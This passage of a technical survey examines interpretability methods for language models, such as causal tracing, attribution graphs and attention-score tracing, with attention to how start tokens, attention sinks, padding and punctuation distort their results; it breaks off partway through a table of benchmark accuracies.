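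The window size matters too. For windows of three, five and ten MLP layers, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one at a time. This may be because the layers work together, but using a window can also make a weak peak look strong.

The measure of the output also matters. Meng's group used the probability of the correct answer. Zhang and Nanda also used the logit difference, which is the raw score for the correct answer minus the raw score for the replacement subject's answer. They divided the sum of the effects at the last subject token by the sum at the subject's middle tokens.

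| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When noise was used to corrupt the input and the logit difference to measure the effect, the middle subject tokens had more effect than the last subject token. The last subject token is therefore less special than the original averages imply, at least for MLP outputs in windows of five layers.

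Researchers must also choose which tokens to corrupt. Zhang and Nanda tested this choice on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end in "Mary". Patching missed most of the three attention heads that copy the answer when they changed the second "John", but almost every version of the method found all three when they changed the first "John" and "Mary". The test did not involve facts, but the same logic applies to them, because patching finds the components that respond to whatever the researcher changes.

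*Relation Also Knows* shows this for facts. Liu and colleagues left the subject clean and added noise to the relation, such as "is a citizen of" in a prompt about the footballer Marco Reus. In GPT-2 XL, the average effect of a layer was then 2.23% at the last relation token and between 0.03% and 0.06% everywhere else. They conclude that the model processes the relation mainly at that token.

Both parts of this result follow partly from the experiment's design. When the subject comes before all the noise, its indirect effect is exactly zero, by the same proof as for the start token. The tiny average for subject tokens can come from prompts such as "The mother tongue language of Isabelle Breitman is", where some of the relation comes before the subject. The last relation token is also the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. The experiment shows that information about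 the relation passes through that position, but it does not show that the subject matters less than the relation, just as an effect of zero does not show that the start token is unimportant.

Instead of adding noise, Li and Janson replaced every subject token's embedding with the same learned embedding. They trained it to minimize the gap between the clean run and the restored one, which should reduce spoofing. On test prompts, the correct answer's probability fell from 30.6% to 8.7% with the learned embedding and to 12.3% with noise, so the learned embedding also hid the subject more completely.

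Recovery was more concentrated in particular layers than it had been with noise. When Li and Janson restored five attention layers at the last prompt token, the best window, layers 30 to 34, recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with at most 20.2% with noise. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7%. Attention layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovered more than 8% when restored alone, so a wide window was no longer essential.

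The high peak is less surprising because the training favours constants that allow a good recovery. The near-zero effects in the middle layers are better evidence, because the same training should have raised them too. These results support Meng's account of the late site and suggest that the small effects spread over many layers in the noise maps came partly from the noise.

Meng and colleagues also compared causal tracing with Integrated Gradients, which they applied to the internal states using 50 points on the path. They plotted the magnitude of each score. The maps were scattered and highlighted neither the last subject token nor the middle MLPs, so Meng and colleagues judged causal tracing more informative. The comparison was visual and treated the tracing pattern as the standard. The later work on corruption shows that this pattern also depends on methodological choices.

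The two methods also use different baselines. If Integrated Gradients used the noised embeddings as its baseline instead of a blank prompt, the start token would score exactly zero there too. A disagreement about the start token may therefore come from the baseline rather than from the difference between gradients and patching.

### Lining up prompts of different lengths

Patching copies a state from one position to the same position in another run. This is easy with noise, which leaves the tokens in place, but replacing the subject with other words can shift the tokens after it. If "The Space Needle" has four tokens and the new subject has three, every later token moves one position earlier, and the state from "in" may be copied to "downtown".

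The simplest solution is to discard such pairs. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) compares the clean and corrupted prompts token by token and labels a position as corrupted if the two tokens there differ. It leaves out examples in which the two versions have different lengths, and does no patching for corruptions that add or drop words. This keeps the comparison exact but restricts it to edits that preserve the number of tokens. An added start token causes no trouble if both versions have it, but misaligns every later position if only one does.

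Averaging over many prompts raises the same problem, even when each pair matches. Position 5 may be part of the subject in one prompt and part of the relation in the next. Some methods for finding circuits, the small parts of a model that carry out a task, avoid the problem by adding up each component's scores over all positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) shows that these scores can cancel out. A connection that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another gets a total of zero, although it matters a great deal at both. In one GPT-2 small task, cancellation changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, while rankings from different subsets of the data differed by only 3.9%.

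Haklay and colleagues solve the alignment problem with a schema, which divides every prompt into labelled spans in a fixed order. Take these two prompts, which ask for a later year in the same century:

| Span | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | The | The |
| Subject | war | Black Plague |
| Link | lasted from | lasted from |
| Start year | 1453 | 1347 |
| Ending | to 14 | to 13 |

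"Black Plague" has at least two tokens and "war" may have only one, but both belong to the subject span. The method first uses a version of attribution patching to score each connection between components at its real positions. It then sums the scores within each span, or between each pair of spans, and averages the sums over all prompts. To test the resulting circuit, it converts the spans back to the real positions in each prompt and removes every connection outside the circuit.

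The circuits that Haklay and colleagues found in GPT-2 small and Llama 3 8B reproduced the models' behaviour with far fewer connections than circuits that ignored position. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could write the schemas and apply them to the prompts. Its schemas worked about as well as human ones when it also received gradient scores showing which tokens influenced the model under study. With these scores, it separated the first two digits of the start year from the last two, as the human schema did, whereas without them it put all four in one span.

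The spans must cover the whole prompt, so a start token must belong to one of them. Grouping it with the opening words is harmless if its state is the same in both runs, because it then adds only zeros to the sum. A delimiter or chat marker after the subject needs its own span, because its state can change when the subject does, and grouping it with its neighbours would hide whether the effect came from the marker or from the words around it.

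Prompts that share a schema must also have the same spans in the same order. "Isabelle Breitman's mother tongue is" and "The mother tongue of Isabelle Breitman is" prompt for the same fact, but they cannot share a schema because the subject comes first in one and after most of the relation in the other. This restriction makes sense under a causal mask, because the model's representation of "mother tongue" can depend on the name only in the first prompt.

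## A comparison of fact recall across model families

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested whether the early MLP site in GPT-2 XL reflects a general rule about where language models keep facts. They traced facts in 17 open-weight models: five from the GPT family, three Llama models, five Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba, and four from DeepSeek. The DeepSeek models are Qwen or Llama models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its R1 model.

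Researchers comparing model families concluded that Qwen-based models recall facts more through attention and less through MLPs. But the families differ in whether their prompts begin with a start token, which could affect the comparison.

### Three tests

For each test, Choe and colleagues used 100 prompts that the models completed correctly. The prompts came from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements that Meng's group built for its work on GPT-2 XL. The tests focused on the last token of the subject.

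- Restoration is ordinary causal tracing, applied to attention or MLP outputs.
- Severing restores a whole state but keeps one layer's attention or MLP output at its corrupted value. If the recovery shrinks, it depended on that output.
- Knockout uses no noise. It sets the attention or MLP updates at the last subject token to zero in five consecutive layers, then checks how many of the model's 50 most likely tokens fit the subject.

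In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, restoration had its largest early effects in the MLPs. In Qwen2.5 1.5B and the Qwen-based DeepSeek model of the same size, early attention outputs also had large effects. To measure how concentrated these effects were, Choe and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

*G* = Σ Σ |*e*(*i*) − *e*(*j*)| / (2 × *L* × Σ *e*(*i*))

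Here *e*(*i*) is the average indirect effect at layer *i*, and *L* is the number of layers. *G* is 0 if all layers have the same effect, and 0.75 if one layer out of four has the whole effect. In the two Qwen-based models, the attention effects were highly concentrated in what the paper calls the fourth layer, which may be the fifth because the paper numbers layers from 0. *G* does not depend on the overall size of the effects, so a high value for attention does not mean that attention matters more than the MLPs.

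Choe and colleagues then severed the most concentrated layer of each kind.

| Model | Fall in indirect effect, MLP severed | Fall, attention severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 84% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84% | 0% |

This doesn't fit the restoration results. In all four models, severing an MLP did far more damage than severing attention. Attention mattered more in GPT-2 XL, the standard example of recall through MLPs, than in the other three models.

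### Gathering the name and looking up the fact

Choe and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the structure of attention. When they sever one attention layer, information can still reach the token through others. An MLP works on each token separately, so severing it cuts the flow directly. They therefore consider severing too weak a test of attention. They may be right, but GPT-2 XL also has other attention routes, and severing one layer there still removed 31% of the effect.

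Both results would make sense if attention gathers the subject's name and the MLPs look up the fact. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found this arrangement when it studied how the open model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. Attention in the first two layers combined the parts of the name at its last token, and the next five MLPs looked up the sport. Replacing all later attention outputs at that token with their averages reduced accuracy only slightly.

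If Qwen works similarly, restoring an early attention output brings the clean first part of the name to the last subject token, and the MLPs can then retrieve the fact. In the severing test, the restored state may already contain the whole name, so attention would add little, but the MLPs would still be needed to retrieve the fact. A large restoration effect would therefore mean only that the name passes through attention, not that attention stores the fact.

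The knockout test agrees better with restoration. Blocking early MLPs hurt GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B most, and blocking early attention also caused a substantial drop in the two Qwen-based models. However, the drop from blocking attention would occur whether attention stores the fact or only gathers the name. The score is also loose. It counts a token as fitting if a separate language model measures it as similar enough to any word on a list drawn from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For the Space Needle, "tower" could count as well as "Seattle". The similarity threshold of 0.7 accepts "combat" for "fight" but rejects "movie" for "cinema".

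The family pattern has exceptions among the other 13 models. GPT-2 Large also had strong early attention effects under restoration. Llama 3.2 3B looked like an MLP model under restoration but lost most when Choe and colleagues blocked its early attention. The 7B Qwen-based DeepSeek model gave inconsistent knockout results, but the Llama-based DeepSeek model behaved like Llama, which suggests that the original model matters more than DeepSeek's further training.

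Choe and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture, but none of the features they compared explains it:

- The MLPs are wider in Llama 3.1 8B (14,336 units) than in Qwen2.5 14B (13,824), although Llama is the MLP model.
- Qwen2.5 1.5B has 336 attention heads and Qwen2.5 14B has 1,920, with GPT-2 XL (1,200) and Llama 3.1 8B (1,024) in between.
- Llama and Qwen both use grouped-query attention, a design in which several heads share keys and values.
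- Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens is much closer in size to Qwen's 152,000 than to GPT-2's 50,000, yet Llama's results resemble GPT-2's.

They suggest that several design choices interact with the training process. Their comparison does not include the start token.

### Which models had a start token

The paper does not report whether the prompts had a start token or how many began with the subject. It reports running all models in Hugging Face's Transformers library, so the library's default settings are the best guide to whether a start token was present.

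Llama 3 tokenizers add a start token by default, GPT-2's does not, and Qwen's have no start token to add. Qwen models were trained without a fixed token before each sequence, according to *Key Concepts*, a page of the developers' documentation. *Gotchas in Tokenizer Behavior Every Developer Should Know* (2025) confirms in code that the Qwen2.5 0.5B tokenizer has no start token.

DeepSeek changed this in its Qwen-based models. Gya123, a Hugging Face user, found that the tokenizer's settings add a start token automatically, so a chat prompt that already had one ended up with two. Whether the tokenizer adds the token may depend on the software version. In a bug report on DeepSeek's model page, a user of Transformers 5.7.0 printed the tokens of a short text, and they didn't include a start token. That version is probably newer than the one Choe and colleagues used.

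| Model | Start token with default settings | Distinctive early effect in restoration |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | No | MLP |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Yes | MLP |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | No | Attention |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Yes, at least in some versions | Attention |

### When the subject is in the sink's position

As noted in the previous section, if a model receives "The Space Needle is in downtown" without a start token, noise on the subject could disturb the attention sink at "The" as well as hide the fact.

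This could produce an early attention effect at "Needle". For example, a head there could have the same numbers as in the earlier start-token example, with weights of 0.80 on "The", 0.15 on "Space" and 0.05 on "Needle" itself, and respective values of 0.05, 1.0 and 0.4. Its clean output would again be 0.21.

Now suppose the noise weakens the sink, so that the weights become 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20. To isolate the effect of the sink, leave the values unchanged:

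0.20 × 0.05 + 0.60 × 1.0 + 0.20 × 0.4 = 0.69

Restoring the clean attention output brings the number back to 0.21. If this helps the model output "Seattle", the trace attributes the improvement to early attention at the last subject token, although part of it comes from undoing an oversized update. The numbers are invented, and Choe and colleagues did not test for this effect.

Fact editing provides indirect evidence that subjects in the first position are unusual. ROME, the editing method that Meng and colleagues introduced alongside causal tracing, rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one MLP, but some single edits ruin the whole model. *The Fall of ROME* (2024) found that in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject in these cases was usually the first token of the prompt, whose internal representation differed markedly from those of later tokens. ROME combined representations taken with and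 without text before the subject, and the mismatch made the weight changes too large. Using only prefixed representations during editing, and putting random text before such subjects when using the edited model, prevented the collapse and kept the edits effective. A subject's position can therefore distort an experiment on factual recall, though this study did not involve tracing.

Choe and colleagues suspected that multi-token subjects might cause Qwen's attention effect, so as a control they rewrote CounterFact prompts to make 100 with one-token subjects. The difference between the families remained, and they concluded that Qwen's reliance on early attention is intrinsic to the model.

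This control does not remove the first-position problem and could make it worse. If "Seattle is in the state of" has no start token and "Seattle" is one token, the whole subject is in the first position. That token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is a transformed copy of the subject. Restoring that output may give the model the city's identity. With a start token in front, the same attention head could put most of its weight on the start token and copy much less of the subject.

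In every model in this control, restoration also had a larger effect at the token just after a one-token subject. Choe and colleagues suggest that one position is too few to build up the facts, so the model continues building them at the next. A sink could have a similar effect, because the first position's state becomes nearly the same whatever word is there. But the increase also appeared in Llama 3.2 1B. If Llama had its usual start token, the subject was not in the first position, so the sink cannot be the whole explanation.

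### What counts against the sink explanation

Like Qwen, GPT-2 is usually run without a start token, yet GPT-2 XL shows the MLP pattern. Its attention sink should also be more vulnerable to tracing noise than Qwen's, because the noise falls on the position vector that creates it. Qwen has no such vector, so its sink probably forms as Llama's does. Llama 3 8B kept its sink in most heads even on random tokens, but this is only weak evidence about Qwen, because noised embeddings are less like normal input than random tokens are.

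The Qwen-based DeepSeek model is even harder to explain. It has a default start token, so no subject would be in the first position, yet it still shows Qwen's attention pattern. Under default settings, both patterns in the table above appear in models with a start token and in models without one. The start token is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference between families, though it could change the size of the effects in a particular model and perhaps contribute to exceptions such as GPT-2 Large.

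### Controls that would decide

The most direct control is to rerun the same prompts in every model with clean text before the subject. For Qwen, the end-of-document token is a natural choice because it separated documents in the training data, so new text often followed it. Neutral words such as "Here is a fact:" would work in any model, but they might change the answer. The researcher would need to try several openings and check that the model still completes each prompt correctly.

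Everything before the noised subject then has an indirect effect of exactly zero, as proved in the previous section, so a nonzero effect there would mean the code has an error. If Qwen's early attention effect stayed the same, a disturbed sink could not be its cause. If it shrank while the effects in the other families did not change, the prompt format would explain part of the difference between Qwen and those families.

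An easier control is to drop the prompts that begin with the subject and average the rest. This needs no new runs if the results for each prompt are still available. But the remaining prompts may ask about different kinds of facts, such as locations instead of native languages, and a subset of 100 prompts may be small. Adding an opening to the same prompts avoids both problems.

It would also help to report the first position separately, because averages by token role combine first subject tokens at position 1 with those at later positions. They also hide cases where a one-token subject starts the prompt, which makes the "last subject token" the first position. Researchers could record how much attention the first position receives in the clean and corrupted runs to check whether the attention sink survives the noise.

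### When padding looks like a start token

Adding a start token can fail if the model also uses that token for padding. Pythia uses one token for start, end and padding. Google DeepMind's experiment used 1,500 athletes, whose names varied in length. A reader asked why a padding token appeared in one of the attention diagrams. The respondent guessed that the team had padded shorter prompts on the left to make them all the same length, and had masked the padding so that no position could attend to it. The respondent added that the team could have avoided padding by using only two-token names.

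The mask matters because the team also found that the most important heads at the end of the prompt mostly attended to the last token of the name, and otherwise to the start token or a newline. The same token at the left edge of a Pythia prompt can therefore be either one that heads attend to when they aren't attending to the name, or padding that no head can attend to, and a list of the tokens does not show which.

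Qwen had no padding token in training, and users commonly pad with the end-of-document token, which is also the opening token suggested above. If a program masks every token with that ID, it hides the opening token too, and the first word may become the sink. The mask therefore has to be based on the padding's positions, not its token ID. *Gotchas in Tokenizer Behavior Every Developer Should Know* describes a similar mistake in training, where excluding padding by ID can also exclude real end tokens.

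Padding on the left can also shift the position numbers. If the software counts two padding tokens when it assigns GPT-2's learned position vectors, the first real word gets the third vector. GPT-2's attention sink depends almost entirely on the first vector, so the shorter prompts in a batch could lose their usual sink while the longest ones keep it. Any difference in results between short and long names could then be partly due to the missing sink.

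## Attribution graphs that leave out the start token

An attribution graph is meant to map a whole computation at once, whereas causal tracing restores one or a few states at a time. The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active units inside the model and the most likely next tokens, and its edges show the direct effect of one node on another. The start token can account for a large share of these effects, and researchers often leave it out of the graph.

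A standard example is the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". To answer "Austin", a model needs to use the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. The prompt never mentions Texas, so a good graph should show where Texas enters the model's computation.

### How the graph is built

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Single MLP neurons often respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a transcoder, a second network that imitates the MLPs with a much larger set of units called features. Only a few features are active at any token, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as Texas. The largest transcoder for their 18-layer test model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token.

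The imitation has an average reconstruction error of about 11.5% in that model and 21.7% in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph uses error nodes to represent what the imitation misses. These nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a researcher can't trace an effect back past them.

The next step is to freeze the attention weights, and the divisors used in normalisation, at their values in the real run. The input to each feature is then a simple sum of edges:

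input to feature *t* = Σ *A*(*s*→*t*), where *A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s*→*t*)

Here *a*(*s*) is the activation of source *s*, and *w*(*s*→*t*) is the sum over all direct routes from *s* to *t*, through the residual stream and through attention heads. Suppose a Texas feature at "Dallas" has an activation of 4, a head at the last position gives "Dallas" an attention weight of 0.6, and the head passes on 0.5 per unit of activation and attention weight. The edge is 4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.2.

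Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. The algorithm takes the absolute value of each edge and rescales the edges into each node to add up to 1. If *M* is the resulting matrix, the total influence over paths of every length is:

*M* + *M*² + *M*³ + … = (*I* − *M*)⁻¹ − *I*

By default, it keeps the most influential nodes until they account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then prunes the edges between them. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes.

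A large start-token effect could distort the pruning. If nodes at the start position had 60% of the influence, they would account for 60 of the 80 percentage points the algorithm keeps, and it would keep only half of the other nodes' influence. If the graph left out the start nodes, the algorithm would keep 80% of the other nodes' influence.

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for making these graphs. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, they found Texas features at "Dallas". They multiplied these features' activations by −4 and added California features, taken from a prompt about Oakland, at 10 times their original strength. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44.1% to 8.7%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30.3%. This is good evidence that the model uses a representation of the state to find the capital.

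Attribution graphs are still evidence about particular prompts. In a joint review of circuit tracing by researchers from five organisations, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe the graphs as "execution traces", which can show how a model arrives at the answer "Austin" but not directly how it stores facts in general.

### Most of the attribution goes to the start token

Researchers usually group and label a graph's features by hand. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated this work and tested it mainly on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their graphs use the model's own MLP neurons instead of transcoder features, but they also freeze attention. For each neuron *m*, they compute an input attribution to every token *i*:

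attribution(*i*) = *x*(*i*) · ∂*m*/∂*x*(*i*)

This is the gradient × input score from the section on gradient attribution, with a neuron's activation as the target instead of an answer's logit. *x*(*i*) is the token's embedding, and the gradient passes through a version of the model with its nonlinear steps frozen.

Arora and colleagues examined 128 random neurons in each layer, using the passages of web text that activated each neuron most strongly. In later layers, most of the attribution went to the start token. They suspected this was related to attention sinks and ignored input attribution to the start token in all their experiments.

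The result is surprising at first, because attention sinks usually have short value vectors. With attention weights frozen, the start token's score reflects only what heads copy from its position, not its ability to draw weight away from other words.

Small contributions from the start token may add up over many layers. The start token attends only to itself, so any credit that the method traces back to its position stays there. If each layer sent 5% of the credit at other positions back to the start position, 64% of the credit would be there after 20 layers, even though no layer took more than 5% of its information from that position. This is only a rough picture because real attributions can be negative, but it would explain why the start token's share is high in later layers.

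The start token's state is the same in every prompt, so it acts like a constant added to a neuron's input. A large share for the start token therefore doesn't mean that the neuron responds mainly to something in that token.

### What clustering and description gain

Arora and colleagues group neurons into clusters by comparing their input attributions and their effects on the output. They measure both with cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists of scores with the same proportions and 0 for lists with nothing in common. Here are invented attributions for three neurons:

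| Neuron | Start token | Dallas | capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| C | −8 | 3 | 0 |

A responds to "Dallas" and B to "capital", but their input similarity is 0.88 when the start token is included and 0 when it is left out. ADAG combines the input and output similarities with a harmonic mean. If A and B had identical effects on the output, their combined similarity would be 0.93 with the start token included, and they would probably end up in the same cluster. With the start token left out, their combined similarity would be 0.

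Leaving out the start token should also improve the descriptions. One language model receives the prompts with high-attribution tokens highlighted and describes what the cluster responds to. A second model uses that description to predict the attributions, and ADAG keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the real ones. If the start token dominates, it could be the only token highlighted, and a useless description could score well. For example, if a ten-token prompt has attributions of 10 for the start token, 2 for "Dallas" and 0 for the rest, predictions that assign attribution only to the start token have a correlation of 0.98 with the real ones.

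These are good reasons to leave the start token out, but Arora and colleagues report no comparison with graphs that include it, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

The clusters found without the start token affect the model's answers. Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7%, and switching off one for capital cities made "Texas" the top answer at 93.4%. For groups of neurons that researchers had chosen by hand, the generated descriptions of inputs scored about as well as a human expert's (0.774 against 0.779). Some descriptions were still poor, such as the one for the Texas cluster, which gives "hard drinks" as an example of a location.

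Leaving out the start token can also hide a real difference. Neurons A and C have a similarity of 1 without it and −0.75 with it, because the start token raises one and lowers the other. If that effect is the same in every prompt, it is a fixed offset and probably doesn't matter for clustering. But if it changes with the attention weight on the start token, it may reflect whether a head has found a matching word. A sensible compromise would be to cluster without the start token and report its share for each neuron separately, using the attributions the method already computes.

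Excluding the start token makes one of the paper's analyses more convincing. Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens explain a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. If they had included the start token, late neurons would have appeared to depend on distant text because most of their attribution would have gone to that token. Excluding it makes neurons look more local, yet the late ones still depended heavily on distant words.

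The rule is less clear for the paper's second model, Qwen3 32B, because Qwen models have no start token. Excluding the start token by its ID would do nothing, while excluding the first position would remove a chat-template token. Either choice could be reasonable, but they are different experiments, and the paper doesn't specify which was used.

### Which positions an intervention changes

ADAG's rule is an example of omission. Hanna and colleagues instead excluded the start position from an intervention.

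Gemma 2 2B normally continues the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays") with "baloncesto en la NBA". In one experiment, the features for Spanish were set to −2 times their original values at every position except the start token, and this continued as the model generated more text. The model then answered in English, with "basket for the Boston Celtics".

The paper doesn't explain the exception, but the exception makes sense. The start token has the same state before a Spanish prompt as before an English one, so reversing a "Spanish" feature there could disturb the attention sink without removing anything Spanish. Since later positions cannot affect the start token, leaving it out of the intervention keeps all its states unchanged.

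By contrast, Arora and colleagues changed neurons at every token position, including the start, to study a prompt that sometimes gets harmful medical advice from Llama. They multiplied the activations of the neurons in a cluster by 0 or 2. Switching off one safety-related cluster raised the rate of harmful advice from 28% to 88% and the rate of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%. The change at the start position could have contributed to the incoherence, but so could the changes at any other position. Repeating the test without changing the start position would show whether it matters.

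The circuit-tracer paper gives no rule for handling the start token in a graph, although the code may contain one. By default, the library runs on TransformerLens, which normally adds a start token, so a user who enters only the Dallas sentence may get an extra input node for that token. Anyone comparing two graphs should check the token list and code version for each.

It is also unclear whether the transcoders were trained on start-token states. Neither Ameisen and colleagues nor Hanna and colleagues specify this, and the answer may vary by transcoder, because circuit-tracer supports transcoders from several sources.

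It makes sense to exclude these states from training because transcoders learn by reducing squared error, which a massive activation can dominate. Suppose an MLP output has length 500 at the start position and 10 at each of 127 other positions, and the transcoder misses each by 10%. The squared error is 2,500 at the start position and 127 across the others combined, so training would mostly reduce the error at the start token.

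Excluding the start token from training also has a drawback. A transcoder that has never encountered the token's states may imitate the MLPs badly at that position, which would produce large error nodes. A graph could then show a strong effect from the start position with no way to explain it. If the software zeroes or omits those errors, the graph looks cleaner but lacks the start token's contribution.

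### What frozen attention hides

Even a graph that includes the start token would show only part of the token's role, because freezing attention preserves the information that heads copy between positions but does not show why they attended to those positions.

In the earlier calculation, a head gave "Dallas" a weight of 0.6 and produced an edge of 1.2. Suppose that in another prompt the same head gives most of its weight to the start token and only 0.05 to "Dallas". The edge falls to 4 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.1, and pruning may remove it. The graph would not show that the head had switched off, or which word switched it off.

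An edge from the start token could at least be a sign of the switch, since it grows when the head gives that token more weight. Leaving out the start token removes this sign too, so a graph with frozen attention and no start token can make a head that attends to the sink look irrelevant.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that their graphs can miss a token's influence on attention. In their graph for completing the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", "National" had almost no influence, and they suspect that it acted mainly by directing attention. They also found cases where frozen attention made their graphs "essentially useless". When Claude 3.5 Haiku read about visiting Aunt Sally and later had to complete "Aunt", the graph showed that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally" but not how the model had picked out that word.

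The interventions used to test the graphs had the same limitation, because they changed features while keeping attention at its original values. Such a test can confirm that a Texas feature affects the answer through the existing attention pattern, but it can't show whether changing the feature would have made a head attend to the start token. A researcher could run each intervention twice, once with attention frozen and once with it free to change, and record the attention weight on the start token. A large difference between the two runs would show that the graph leaves out something important.

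### Explaining attention scores

Anthropic's researchers addressed part of this problem a few months later. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain the raw score that a head gives to each position before softmax. They break down the states at both positions into features, using sparse autoencoders, which are similar to transcoders but reconstruct a state instead of an MLP's output. The score is then a sum over pairs:

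*s*(*i*,*j*) = Σ (component at *i*) · *W* · (component at *j*)

*W* combines the head's query and key matrices. The components are the active features, a bias and a reconstruction error. For each pair of components, one at the attending position and one at the attended position, the method calculates how much the pair raises or lowers the attention score. It also calculates how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph, so a researcher can identify which heads to examine.

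In the Aunt Sally example, the relevant heads matched features for the name of an aunt or uncle at the second "Aunt" with similar features at "Sally". Kamath and colleagues scaled down these features at "Sally", but only where the heads used them to compute attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The earlier graph did not explain why the heads attended to "Sally".

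They don't discuss the start token, but the method could be applied to it. Since the start token's state is the same in every prompt, its score varies only with the attending position and, in many models, the distance between the two. The pairs could therefore show which features at the last word make a head attend to the sink. In GPT-2, where a fixed query bias strengthens the sink, part of the score should appear as a bias term.

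Explaining one score is not enough to explain an attention weight, however, because softmax makes positions compete. Here is an invented head whose scores change only at the start token:

| Position | Score, first prompt | Weight | Score, second prompt | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 3 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Dallas | 1 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.58 |
| capital | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 |

The weight on "Dallas" increases fivefold, although its score stays at 1, because the score at the start token is lower. A researcher who examined only the pairs for "Dallas" would miss this cause. Kamath and colleagues name this competition between positions as a limitation. Their method computes scores for all positions, but someone still has to look for the important competitors by hand.

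For the start token, a simple comparison could do much of this work. Softmax implies that:

log(weight on Dallas / weight on start token) = score for Dallas − score for start token

Subtracting one list of pairs from the other would therefore show which features made the head attend to the subject rather than the sink. This works only if the autoencoder reconstructs the start token's state well. Otherwise, much of the difference would end up in the error terms.

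Other methods also try to explain why heads attend where they do. Tassis and Crovella (2026) look for signals in a few dimensions of the model's states that cause attention between two tokens. Their method, ACC++, needs only one run of the original model and no transcoder, so its results don't depend on which states a transcoder was trained on. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, offers graphs of Qwen3 1.7B that list the features responsible for attention between positions. Qwen has no start token, so the attention sink may fall on the first word of the prompt. A rule that hides the first position could then also hide part of the subject.

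## Punctuation that stores context

A full stop at the end of a clause, unlike a start token, can attend to all the words before it. In "The Space Needle is a tower. It is in the city of", the full stop's state could contain the subject's name, the fact that it is a tower, or even the answer, Seattle. A researcher who excludes every delimiter may therefore leave out part of the recall process.

Some full stops are attention sinks, with a state almost as constant as the start token's. Evidence that a full stop stores context also has to rule out this role.

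### Recovering a text from one token

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how much of a text they could reconstruct from a single token. They combined the token's states from all layers into one vector and passed it to a trainable copy of the model, which tried to generate everything before that token. The score is:

*C*(*i*) = −log P(text before token *i* | states at token *i*)

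A lower *C* means the token's states reveal more of the text. On random fragments of Wikipedia, determiners (words like "the") and punctuation had the lowest average scores in all the OPT, Phi and Llama models tested. Prepositions also scored low, while nouns and adjectives scored high. This may be because almost anything can follow "the" or a full stop, so the model needs a lot of context at those positions to predict the next word.

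In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test on seven models, including GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B. They trained a small network to reconstruct a sentence from the state of its full stop at a single layer, and counted only word-for-word matches. For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", built from 80 nouns and 16 verbs, the network reconstructed every sentence correctly at all five layers tested in each model. About 100,000 such sentences are possible, too many for guessing to explain the result. Accuracy was typically above 85% for lists of three to five nouns and above 50% for more complex sentences.

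So a full stop's state can contain the words of a sentence and their order. But as McCoy and colleagues point out, the newly trained network reconstructed the sentences. The language model might never use that information. The same limit applies to the scores in *LLM-Microscope*.

### What deletion shows

To test whether these tokens matter, Razzhigaev and colleagues deleted them from the prompts of two benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BABILong has questions about facts scattered through up to 4,000 tokens of mostly irrelevant text. They removed punctuation, stop words (common function words such as "the" and "and"), or only articles. In a milder version, GPT-4o removed only the stop words and punctuation that it classed as unnecessary to the meaning. The table gives accuracy in percent.

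| Test and model | Original | No punctuation | No stop words | Neither | No articles | GPT-4o removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama 3.2 3B | 39.8 | 39.1 | 34.7 | 34.2 | 38.6 | 37.7 |
| MMLU, Mistral 7B v0.1 | 42.3 | 41.1 | 35.9 | 35.0 | 41.3 | 39.2 |
| MMLU, Llama 3 8B | 43.0 | 41.9 | 36.5 | 35.1 | 41.5 | 40.3 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36.2 | 34.8 | 33.2 | 32.2 | 35.6 | 34.6 |
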